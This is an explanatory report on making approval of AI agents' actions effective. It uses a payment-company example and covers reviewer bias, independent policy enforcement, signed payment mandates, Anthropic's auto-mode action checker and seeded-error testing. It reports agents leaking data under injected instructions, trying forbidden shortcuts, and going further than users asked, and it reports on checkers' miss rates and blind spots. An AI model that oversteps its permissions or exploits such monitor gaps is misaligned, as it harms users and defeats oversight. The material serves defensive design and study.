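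A randomised trial had better results. Douglass and colleagues (2018) gave nurses a simulated patient and planted two errors. Every pair of nurses caught a wrong vial, compared with 54% of nurses who checked alone. For a wrong dose, the figures were 33% and 9%. Pairs did better than we would expect if the two nurses' mistakes were unrelated, which would be 79% for the vial and 17% for the dose. However, the trial had only 43 pairs, and the difference for the wrong dose could be due to chance. The nurses also knew they were in a simulation, while those in the children's hospital were doing their ordinary work.

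Together, these studies suggest that a second check can work, but that in daily routine it tends to become a confirmation of the first. In the payment company, a clerk who sees the agent's rationale and a colleague's approval is in effect doing a primed check. The teachers in the grading experiment stayed close to a grade they believed came from a colleague, and a second approver may treat a colleague's approval the same way.

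#### Making the second approval count

The second reviewer should decide without seeing the first reviewer's decision or the agent's rationale. The AI Act similarly requires two people to verify a biometric match "separately". Either reviewer should be able to stop the payment, although this means more false refusals. If each reviewer refuses 1% of correct payments, the company could have up to 20 false refusals a month instead of 10, at an extra cost of about $200.

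Giving the second person different evidence often helps more than having them repeat the first review. Suppose another clerk repeats the whole review. At four minutes a payment, this takes about 65 hours a month and catches about three more wrong payments, worth about $6,300. The second person could instead phone the supplier about each of the 20 payments to changed accounts, using a number already on file. That takes about three hours and could catch all four fraudulent payments, worth $8,000, which neither clerk could have caught from the original screen.

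Two AI systems, like two clerks, can agree and both be wrong if they rely on the same false evidence. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar. Comparing the answers can expose a mistake that only one agent makes. But if both agents read the same forged letter, both may report that the supplier has changed banks.

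### Who takes the blame

Naming a reviewer also gives people someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The blame lands on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

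One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when a valve received the signal to close, so the operators believed that it had closed, but it was stuck open. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the panel did not directly show the valve's position. A clerk who approves a payment to a fraudster without being able to see the account number is in a similar situation.

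*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) notes that a person may remain responsible for the final decision while the system shapes it by shifting their attention and confidence. An approval log wouldn't record this influence.

Instructions can protect reviewers from blame or expose them to it. If an AI system causes harm, how closely the reviewer followed the instructions will matter, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. If a company tells clerks to "verify every payment" but gives them 1.7 minutes for each, they can't follow the instruction and will look negligent when something goes wrong.

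This doesn't mean that reviewers should never answer for their decisions, since accountability for accuracy reduced errors in the flight simulator. It can only help with errors that the reviewer is able to catch. The company can decide in advance who answers for what:

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The invoice and the order on the screen had different amounts, and the clerk had time to compare them | The clerk |
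| The screen left out the account number | Whoever approved the screen's design |
| The clerk had 250 payments to review that day | The manager who set the workload |
| The clerk had no training in the type of contract involved | The manager who assigned the payment |
| The clerk refused, and a manager ordered the payment anyway | The manager |

In the last case, the log must record who overruled whom. If it shows only the final approval under the clerk's name, the company will blame the clerk, the only person who tried to stop the payment.

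## Enforcing the limit independently of the model and the reviewer

With independent enforcement, the payment software applies the limit itself and blocks a payment that breaks it before the payment reaches the bank. If anyone can waive a $5,000 cap, or a manager can push through a payment that the clerk has refused, the log may record who was responsible, but it won't prevent the loss.

### A written limit and an enforced one

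Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called the underlying principle complete mediation, meaning that the system must check every access to every protected object. They pictured a wall around the object, with one door and a guard. This arrangement fails if there is a second door, or if the person asking to come in can change the guard's orders. They also distrusted systems that save time by relying on an earlier check, as a "don't ask again" button does, because the permission may have changed since.

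For the payment company, complete mediation means the agent can reach the bank only through the payment software. If the agent also has a password for the bank's website, the cap covers only the payments the agent sends through the software.

The company could instead write "Never pay more than $5,000" in the agent's instructions. The model would read that sentence alongside the invoices and letters, and would usually, but not always, follow it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. An agent with only a written warning leaked secret data in all five trials when a document contained hostile instructions. It leaked nothing when software checked each email before it was sent. In another test, agents were required to get a supervisor's approval before querying a drug database. They made 40 unauthorised queries in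 15 runs without enforcement and none with it. These were small tests on older models, and newer models may follow written rules more reliably.

Some models follow written approval rules more reliably than others. In *SOCpilot* (2026), a paper on AI help with security incidents, models given the same policy text broke its approval rules at different rates. A fixed check on their proposals cut violations to nearly zero for every model.

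More recent coding agents seldom try to take forbidden actions. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave three agents tasks with forbidden shortcuts and put a gate in front of the service they were using. The agents tried a shortcut in 5 of 90 steps, three times without a written rules file and twice with one, and the gate blocked every request. Without the gate, such requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. There were too few attempts to show whether the written rules helped, and a scripting error meant that agents with and without the file couldn't be compared in the ungated runs. In a separate set of coding tasks, one agent followed a written rule that clashed with the task, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99% to 68%.

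Organisations may not know which of their written rules software enforces. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules in them had a matching built-in control, depending on how exact the match had to be. A setting can enforce "Never run npm publish" by blocking the command, but enforcing "never put customer secrets in logs" requires someone to judge what counts as a secret. A developer who writes either rule gets no sign of whether anything will enforce it. Yan counted available controls whether or not developers had switched them on, so the share of rules in force may be lower still.

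Written rules are still useful because an agent that follows them makes fewer requests that the software must refuse. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls them "Pretty Please" prompts and recommends them for guiding a model but not for enforcing a policy.

### One payment from request to log

Take the forged $1,900 invoice from Harlow Heating again. With independent enforcement, the payment would go through five steps:

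1. **Request.** The agent sends the payment software an instruction with fixed fields: amount, account number, supplier, invoice number and order number. It has no other way to pay.
2. **Fixed rules.** The software compares the amount with the $5,000 cap and with the order, adds it to the month's total, looks for the account on the list of confirmed accounts, and searches for an earlier payment of the same invoice. If a field is blank or no rule covers the payment, it refuses.
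3. **Approval.** The software builds the clerk's screen from the same instruction. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one digit of the instruction, and stores the clerk's approval with that code.
4. **Execution.** Immediately before paying, the software recalculates the hash and applies the fixed rules again. If the hash has changed, the approval no longer counts. Each approval works once.
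5. **Log.** The software records the instruction, the result of each rule, the clerk's decision and the bank's reply, in a place where neither the agent nor the clerk can edit them.

The Harlow payment fails at the second step because the account ending 7731 is not on the list. The forged letter may have convinced the agent and might have convinced the clerk, but the software doesn't use the letter.

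| Step | Errors it stops | Errors it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Payments that the agent tries to make outside the software | A properly completed request for a wrong payment |
| Fixed rules | Amounts over the cap or the order, unconfirmed accounts, repeated invoice numbers | Work that the contract doesn't cover, at the agreed price |
| Approval | Wrong payments that the clerk recognises | Wrong payments that the clerk has been persuaded to approve |
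| Execution | Changes made after the click, second use of one approval, accounts removed from the list since | A wrong payment that still meets every rule |
| Log | None, but it helps the company find errors afterwards | Money that has already gone |

Refusing by default at the second step follows another principle from Saltzer and Schroeder. A mistake in a rule that grants permission usually blocks something legitimate, so people soon complain, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids things lets something through and may go unnoticed for years.

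The hash closes a gap between checking and acting. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), on AI agents that develop trading strategies, tests a safeguard of this kind by swapping an approved strategy for one that behaves identically but differs in its bytes. This test is strict but sensible, because software can more easily tell whether two files are identical than whether they are equivalent. Chen and colleagues note in their survey of agents that operate computers that even a short delay can open the same gap.

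Based on the earlier figures, the fixed rules would stop 12 of the 20 wrong payments a month: the four to changed accounts and the eight that don't match their orders. These would be stopped even if the clerk were persuaded to approve them. The other eight break a rule in the contract, and persuasion can still affect whether the clerk catches them. At a catch rate of 31%, the clerk would approve five or six of these, compared with about 11 wrong approvals without the new rules.

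#### Who can change the rules

If the list blocks a payment, a fraudster will try to get an account added to it. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this problem with a user called O'Hara. Checking whether O'Hara can open a file means checking the file's permissions, whether O'Hara can change those permissions, and whether O'Hara can change who may change them.

The company therefore has to protect its list at least as well as its payments. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended mechanisms that need two keys, held by different people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to compromise what they protect. One employee could confirm new accounts by phone and the clerk could approve payments, with neither able to do the other's job. The agent should not be able to do either. A manager's power to raise the cap needs the same protection, because otherwise one persuasive email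 to the manager could be enough to get it raised.

### What fixed rules get wrong

Fixed rules are only as good as their wording and the facts they are applied to. Palumbo and colleagues can guarantee that their system enforces a policy only if every relevant action passes through the system and the facts supplied to it are accurate. The guarantee doesn't prevent harm that the policy permits. *NOMOS* (2026) similarly points out that an enforcement system without judgement applies a defective rule exactly as written.

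The facts that would show an action breaks a rule are often missing from what the agent can read. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, gave five models 60 requests that looked ordinary but broke a company rule, and each model carried out between 54 and 59 of them. In one request, a user asked the agent to share a folder with a new engineer, and the folder contained a document restricted to the personnel department. More care would not have revealed the problem, because nothing the agent could read marked the document as restricted.

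Wu and Gong then built a checker that could use the company's records on people and documents. It judged 93% of cases correctly, compared with 69% for one that examined only the content. They designed both the test and the checker, so the figure shows what is possible under good conditions. Still, the result suggests that a company gains more by connecting its checks to the right records than by writing longer instructions.

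Fixed rules also block legitimate actions. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports 22 test runs with false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had authorised the recipient in ordinary prose, but the system did not use that prose for its list of permitted recipients. The payment company would have the same problem if a manager approved a supplier by email but nobody added the supplier to the list.

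These refusals can leave many ordinary tasks unfinished. In a test of agents under attack, Palumbo and colleagues reduced the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of tasks that agents completed when there was no attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. The effect depends heavily on the rules and the work. In a simulated airline service desk, enforcement raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%, and agents often recovered after a refusal and found the permitted way to finish.

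*APEX* (2026) tested spending limits in a payment system for agents. The limits cut total spending by 27.3%, but only 52.8% of requests went through. Lower spending alone does not show that the limits work, since that also depends on how many of the blocked purchases were needed.

### Limits that the user signs

The five steps above require everyone to trust the company's own software. When an agent buys from an outside shop, the shop and the card provider also need to know what the user allowed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives them proof through digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

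AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. Suppose a user wants the agent to buy a boiler part for up to $500 while the user is away. The purchase then works as follows:

1. The agent drafts the limits. The user reads and signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model involved. The signed limits are called open mandates. According to AP2, they can include a budget and the permitted means of payment. Eco, a company that has published a guide to the protocol, adds permitted payees and a range of dates.
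2. The open mandates name the agent's own key, so another agent can't use them. They should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The agent finds the part, and the merchant signs the checkout, which is the final list of items and prices.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for this one purchase. A hash ties them to the merchant's checkout.
5. The provider of the user's payment details compares the closed payment mandate with the user's signed limits before it releases those details. The merchant makes a similar check on what the agent is buying. Both must use deterministic code, which always gives the same answer to the same input.
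6. The merchant and its payment processor issue signed receipts, which either side can produce in a dispute.

If a dishonest seller persuades the agent to pay $600, the payment provider refuses, because the comparison doesn't take the agent's reasons into account. When the user is present, AP2 also allows a simpler version in which the user signs the final checkout directly, which binds the approval to that exact action.

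With signed limits, the user also sets the $500 before any seller has argued for a particular part, which should make the decision easier to get right. But the agent drafts the limits, so it could propose $5,000 for a $500 part, and a user who approves without reading would sign that. Within the limits, the agent can still buy the wrong part or choose the seller that pays a commission.

To prevent several purchases on the same open mandate, AP2 forbids the agent to attempt another until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. This safeguard depends on the agent's compliance, although the agent is the one participant that AP2 treats as untrusted. A company that adopts AP2 should confirm that its payment provider also refuses a second use of the mandate.

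AP2 is designed for shopping, and its specification contains no evidence on how much fraud it prevents. It doesn't fit supplier invoices directly, because these don't usually come with a signed checkout, but the idea would transfer. If Harlow Heating signed its invoices with a key that the payment company already had on file, a forger without that key could not produce a validly signed invoice.

### Letting a second model review the action

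A person or a second model can judge whether a contract covers a repair, or whether a shell command goes beyond what a developer asked for, but fixed rules and signatures cannot. The automated checker in Anthropic's trial is one such second model, and is part of a Claude Code feature called auto mode.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an agent in auto mode can read files, search, and edit files inside the project without a check, because these actions change nothing or are easy to review and undo. A checker reviews shell commands, web requests and most other actions. A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders only what the first blocked. After a refusal, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

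#### Withholding the agent's arguments

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, which keeps hostile text in them from reaching the checker.

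So unlike most human reviewers, the checker never sees a rationale. Anthropic compared this design with two others. The checker did worse on a test of actions that went too far when it also received the agent's text and the results of the agent's actions. Given only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

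One drawback of the design is that when the agent tries to delete a job by its number, the checker can't tell whether the number came from a real record or the agent made it up.

In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, it interpreted "clean up" more broadly than the user meant. Removing the agent's arguments doesn't prevent this error, because the misleading evidence comes from the user.

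#### Comparing the checker with people

In the trial with 1,053 paid testers, who refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, Anthropic ran auto mode on the same commands. The published totals give the full overlap:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89.0%) |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode would have stopped alone, and 76 points more than the testers would have stopped alone.

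The testers also refused only 5.2% of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, instead of six. Some commands were probably harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous. But the testers were clicking through routine prompts, so the result doesn't show how many of these commands a careful reviewer would catch.

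The trial did not measure how many safe commands auto mode would have blocked. The 0.4% figure suggests auto mode didn't get its score by blocking nearly everything, but that figure comes from an earlier version and different users.

Data from real use suggest the same thing but are much weaker evidence. Among the flagged sessions that a model graded for severity, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

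The rates also cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety system flagged in each mode. Suppose that 63 sessions in each mode contained serious harm, but the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions. The rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. Without the rate of serious harm across all sessions in each mode, the comparison can't establish that auto mode prevented any harm.

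Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the checker with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already seen some of the attacks used to calculate that figure, but the checker also improved on a set that Apollo had kept back. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

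In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so the test is almost no evidence of how well the checker works. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about the effect of a checker, since 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automated reviewer.

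#### Whether it can replace people

Anthropic argues for replacing routine approval prompts because people who face dozens or hundreds of them a day approve nearly everything. A checker that misses one dangerous command in nine is a large improvement on such a reviewer, and it doesn't get worse as the session goes on. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the change, since auto mode lets customers run Claude for longer.

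Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Its engineers wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

The checker may share the agent's blind spots, because both are Claude models. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that language models acting as evaluators can favour outputs like their own. Withholding the agent's explanation doesn't help if both models misunderstand the same command. The 89% result doesn't rule this out, because the trial's organisers chose the dangerous commands. In the earlier test, the 52 actions were Claude's own, and the checker caught 83% of them. The gap is too small and the tests too different to prove a shared blind spot, but a company should give more weight to results on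 errors its own agent has made.

The checker may also lack context. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the checker may allow a risky action when the user's intent is unclear or when it doesn't have enough information about the user's systems. For example, the checker may have no information showing that a database called "test" holds live orders, even if the developer knows it does. Anthropic has since given the checker more facts, such as whether a code repository is public, but can't provide facts that nobody has recorded.

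These concerns matter more as auto mode spreads. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its subscription plans, starting the following week. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, except in a configuration for health data. Anthropic's published results cover only Claude Code. An assistant that sends emails or edits shared documents will make other kinds of mistakes, and the 89% figure doesn't predict how many of those the checker will catch.

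Auto mode also falls short of fully independent enforcement. Anthropic designed the checker never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets outside the organisation, but users can switch to another mode or run the command themselves. A company that wants a firm limit still needs permission rules or a sandbox that its users can't turn off.

At the payment company, an automated reviewer makes most sense for the eight wrong payments a month that break a contract rule, since fixed rules already stop the other 12. It would receive the invoice lines and the text of the contract, but not the agent's rationale. Suppose it caught half of the eight. If its misses were unrelated to the clerk's, about three wrong payments would get past both, instead of the five or six that get past the clerk alone. If the four it caught included every payment the clerk would have caught, four would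 still get through.

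## Testing whether the approval step works

The catch rates used so far for the payment company come from other people's experiments. To measure its own, the company has to slip known wrong payments into the queue and count how many the clerks refuse. A test has six steps:

1. List the kinds of wrong payment that can reach the clerks, with the cost of each.
2. Build seeded errors of each kind, and similar payments that are right.
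3. Make sure the seeded errors can't execute.
4. Release them at random times over a fixed period.
5. Score each decision and the reason the clerk gives for it.
6. Compare the result with a minimum catch rate chosen before the test began.

### Building seeded errors

The best test cases come from the company's own history. An auditor can take wrong payments that audits and supplier disputes uncovered, then change the names, dates and amounts. The agent should write the recommendation and rationale from the altered documents, since reviewers might notice text written by a tester.

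Seeded errors should also pass the software's fixed rules, because clerks never see payments that the software has blocked. A company whose software rejects repeated invoice numbers learns little by seeding repeated invoices. It should mostly seed bills for work that the contract doesn't cover.

The choice of planted errors can greatly affect the catch rate. In the coding experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed one planted defect, a billing total that ignored refunds, 75% of the time and another only 8% of the time. A company that plants only easy errors will overestimate how well its reviewers catch mistakes.

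Two experienced people who didn't create the test errors should agree that each one is wrong. In the first Magentic-UI study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant noticed a mistake but thought it was acceptable. A simple count would treat this as a missed error. Testers should also check why reviewers refuse an action, because a clerk who refuses a repair that isn't covered because the supplier's name looks unfamiliar hasn't found the error.

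To keep seeded errors from executing, the payment software can store a list of them that neither the agent nor the clerks can see, and reject any that a clerk approves. As a second safeguard, each one can use the number of an account that the company owns. The software should leave seeded errors out of the monthly total and the accounting records. A clerk may phone the supplier about a seeded invoice, so the phone number on the screen should reach a tester. For shell commands, swapping the text of the prompt is enough, as in Anthropic's trial.

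Clerks should know that the company seeds errors, but not when. They should also be told whether they caught each one, since they rarely find out about a wrong approval in ordinary work. When the company is measuring a catch rate, it can hold these results until the test ends, because feedback changes how people review.

### What airport screening has shown

Airports have used seeded errors for years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many countries require the system and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats. Those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial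 training.

The images sometimes look unrealistic, which Riz à Porta and colleagues say could make the system less effective. A screener might learn to recognise the fakes instead of the threats. The payment company can check for this by mixing past real errors with seeded ones and asking clerks to tell them apart. If they can, the measured catch rate is probably higher than the rate for real errors.

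Seeding also makes wrong payments less rare, and people miss things more often when they are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeding alone improves detection. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. A T appeared on 10% of the ordinary screens. Some blocks also included screens known to contain a T, and after each of these the students saw where it had been. In those blocks, students found more of the ordinary Ts, and false alarms did not increase. In a later experiment with eye tracking, the share of targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

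When students had to look for both T and O but the researchers seeded only one of the letters, students got no better at finding the other. This may be because they looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen more often, as eye tracking showed. Becker and colleagues concluded that the benefit of seeding came from targets seeming more common, not from feedback alone.

The participants were students searching for letters in a laboratory, so the effect may differ in size at airports or with invoices. The payment company should still consider the effect when it designs and interprets its test. If it seeds only inflated amounts, clerks may check amounts more closely without checking contract clauses any more closely. If it seeds errors for a month and then stops, clerks may catch fewer wrong payments afterwards than during the test. Seeding errors at a low, steady rate avoids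 that problem and may improve the review itself.

Ten seeded errors a month would raise the share of wrong payments from 2% to about 3%. The scattered known targets in the first letter experiment raised the share of screens with a T by more, from 10% to 25%, so the company should expect a smaller effect. Under the signal detection model used earlier, a clerk with a *d′* of 3.0 who treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad would catch about 63% of wrong payments, up from 58%.

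### How many seeded errors a test needs

Suppose clerks catch 40 of 50 seeded errors. The measured catch rate is 80%, but another 50 errors would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured one. If *c* is the measured catch rate, *n* is the number of seeded errors and *k* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(*c* + *k*²/2*n* ± *k*√[*c*(1 − *c*)/*n* + *k*²/4*n*²]) ÷ (1 + *k*²/*n*).

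If clerks catch 40 of 50 deliberately planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 67% to 89%. Even if they catch all of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be as low as about 84%.

The formula assumes that the 50 decisions are independent. If the company made ten forged letters and used each five times, a clerk fooled by one copy would probably be fooled by the others. If decisions on copies of the same letter had a correlation of 0.3, the 50 errors would give about as much information as 23 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 60% to 91%. It is better to build 50 different errors.

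Comparing two versions of an approval step takes far more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *c*₁ to *c*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of seeded errors in each group has to be about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*c*₁(1 − *c*₁) + *c*₂(1 − *c*₂)] ÷ (*c*₁ − *c*₂)².

| Fall in catch rate | Seeded errors in each group | Time to test both groups at ten a month |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 18 years |
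| 80% to 70% | 290 | Nearly 5 years |
| 80% to 60% | 79 | 16 months |
| 80% to 50% | 36 | 7 months |

If persuasive rationales lowered the catch rate from 80% to 70%, a test in the live queue would need about 580 seeded errors to detect the drop. Many organisations can't seed that many, and the agent would have changed several times before the test ended. A small test may find "no significant difference" only because it used too few errors to detect one.

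### Testing for persuasion

A company can get an answer sooner by testing persuasion in separate sessions. Suppose it creates 60 wrong payments and 60 right ones, with three versions of each. All three versions recommend paying and show the same documents, but one has no rationale, one has a neutral rationale, and one has a rationale the agent wrote to be as convincing as possible without making anything up. The two rationales should be about the same length.

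Six clerks review all 120 payments, with each clerk seeing each payment in only one version. Software assigns the versions at random, so that every clerk gets 20 wrong payments of each kind and two clerks see each version of each payment. Every clerk works with all three versions, so a sharp clerk can't make one version look safer than another. At four minutes a payment, the test takes each clerk about eight hours, preferably spread over several days.

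Each version gets 120 decisions on wrong payments, enough to detect a fall from 80% to about 64%. Comparing no rationale with a neutral one shows whether giving reasons sways the clerks, and comparing the neutral rationale with the persuasive one shows whether the style of argument matters. The company should choose these comparisons before it sees the results.

Counting the correct payments that clerks refuse helps to explain any difference in how many wrong ones they catch. Suppose that without a rationale the clerks catch 96 of 120 wrong payments and refuse 12 of 120 correct ones, a *d′* of 2.1. With the persuasive rationale, they catch only 77 wrong payments. If they now refuse only 4 correct ones, *d′* is 2.2, so they have become readier to approve but are no worse at telling correct payments from wrong ones. If they still refuse 12, *d′* has fallen to 1.6, and the rationale is making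 wrong payments harder to recognise. Telling clerks to be more cautious would help only if they have become readier to approve.

The company should also record how long each decision takes, since a rationale that doesn't change the catch rate is still a drawback if it doubles the reading time. It can test the effect of invented facts separately, for instance with a rationale that falsely claims someone has confirmed a new account.

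Because half the payments in these sessions are wrong and the clerks know they are in a test, they will probably catch more errors than on an ordinary day and may be harder to persuade. If rationales still have a clear effect, that is a good reason to change the screen, but finding no effect is weaker evidence that they are harmless.

### Confident reviewers who miss errors

Asking reviewers how well they are doing is much easier than seeding errors, but it gives poor information. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 participants with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks, two of which contained a silent defect. The researchers had told them that the supplied checks covered only basic functionality, and the defects passed those checks.

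Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. After 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

Most of them had not been idle. The researchers traced how far participants got in each task:

| Stage reached | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
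| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest drop-off was between checking in general and checking something specific. To expose the billing defect, for example, a participant had to enter a charge with an equal refund and see whether the total came to zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal it. A company that logs only whether a clerk "performed a check" would count both kinds of check.

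Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. They averaged 4.14 out of 5 on tasks where participants fixed the defect and 3.49 where they missed it. "Did you check this one more carefully than usual?" may therefore be a better question than "Are you sure?" However, a clerk who knows a manager will read the response may not answer honestly.

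Participants saw their results after the first three tasks. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but when they did, they found the defect more often. Practice may explain part of this improvement. Their confidence barely changed, so feedback seems to have improved their work but not their judgement of it.

Any alertness after a visible failure may wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this evidence is weak. It is still a reason to space seeded errors apart, because clerks who have just learned that they missed one may catch the next more easily than usual.

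The tasks were short, and at least one participant admitted trying less hard because the stakes felt low. Reviewers protecting real money or live systems may do better.

### Warning signs in ordinary logs

Logs can't replace seeded errors, but they cover every decision and take almost no effort to check. They are most useful for deciding where to test next.

| Sign | What it can show | What it can't show |
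|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | A sudden change in the agent, the queue or the clerks | Whether clerks refuse the right payments |
| Seconds per decision | Decisions too quick for anyone to have read the screen | Whether slower decisions were careful |
| Decline over a shift | Faster approvals and fewer refusals late in the day | Whether fatigue is the cause, unless payments arrive in random order |
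| Amounts clustered under the cap | That someone, or the agent, may be aiming for the limit | Whether those payments are wrong |
| Documents opened | That a clerk never looked at the contract | Whether a clerk who opened it understood it |

Time per decision can reveal a careless approval, such as a three-page contract approved in four seconds, but it can't show that a four-minute approval was sound. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time probably went on repairing the code. In the emissions experiment, people spent almost the same time on wrong figures as on right ones.

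A reviewer who looks inactive in a log may be thinking. Participants who fixed a silent defect went without typing for 62% of the task, compared with 43% for those who missed it, and the amount of cursor movement did not distinguish the two groups. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict who would catch a defect either, so more intrusive monitoring of clerks would probably add little.

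### Measuring the work that review takes

The number of reviews an agent needs matters as well as how good they are. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) of the AI company Scale AI compared 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer. Answers above a threshold went through automatically, and the rest went to a clinician. If *q* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* the share of those that are right and *h* the share of reviewed cases that end up right, then

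reliability = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*h*.

Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet the same reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%, a difference of 96 cases per 1,000. A company that compared only their accuracy would have missed this difference.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would produce the right result 90% of the time, but no clinician reviewed the cases. If the true figure were 80%, combined reliability would fall by almost four percentage points for GPT-5.4 and three for Sonnet 5. They acknowledge that their results depend on this assumption and propose reporting the lowest review success rate at which a system would still meet its target.

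They also chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, because a threshold usually looks best on the cases used to choose it. The payment company should likewise test a redesigned screen with new seeded errors, not the ones that led to the redesign.

### Deciding what to change

The company can work out its own minimum before the test. Suppose a four-minute check costs $2 in staff time. Reviewing 1,000 payments then costs $2,000 a month, and ten false refusals add $200. With fixed rules in place, the wrong payments that reach the clerk are the eight a month that break a contract rule, worth $16,000. Review pays for itself if

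catch rate > cost of review and false refusals ÷ losses that review could prevent,

which is about 14% here. But these payments go to real suppliers, and on the earlier assumption the company recovers 80% of such money. Review could then prevent only $3,200 of lasting losses, and the minimum rises to 69%.

Suppose clerks catch 12 of 40 errors planted in contracts. The 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 18% to 45%, which is entirely above 14% and below 69%, so more testing is unlikely to change the decision. The decision depends on how much money the company actually gets back.

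Redesigning the step makes sense if the catch rate is too low but the test shows a cause the company can fix. If clerks do well with the documents alone but badly when they also see a rationale, the rationale should be shown later or removed. If they do badly even when rested and without a recommendation, they need better information or the work needs a different reviewer.

The company should lower the caps if it couldn't bear the loss implied by the bottom of the interval. At a catch rate of 18%, the clerks would approve between six and seven wrong payments a month, or about $13,000. A company that can afford to lose only $10,000 could set tighter monthly limits for the suppliers involved until a redesigned approval step passes its test.

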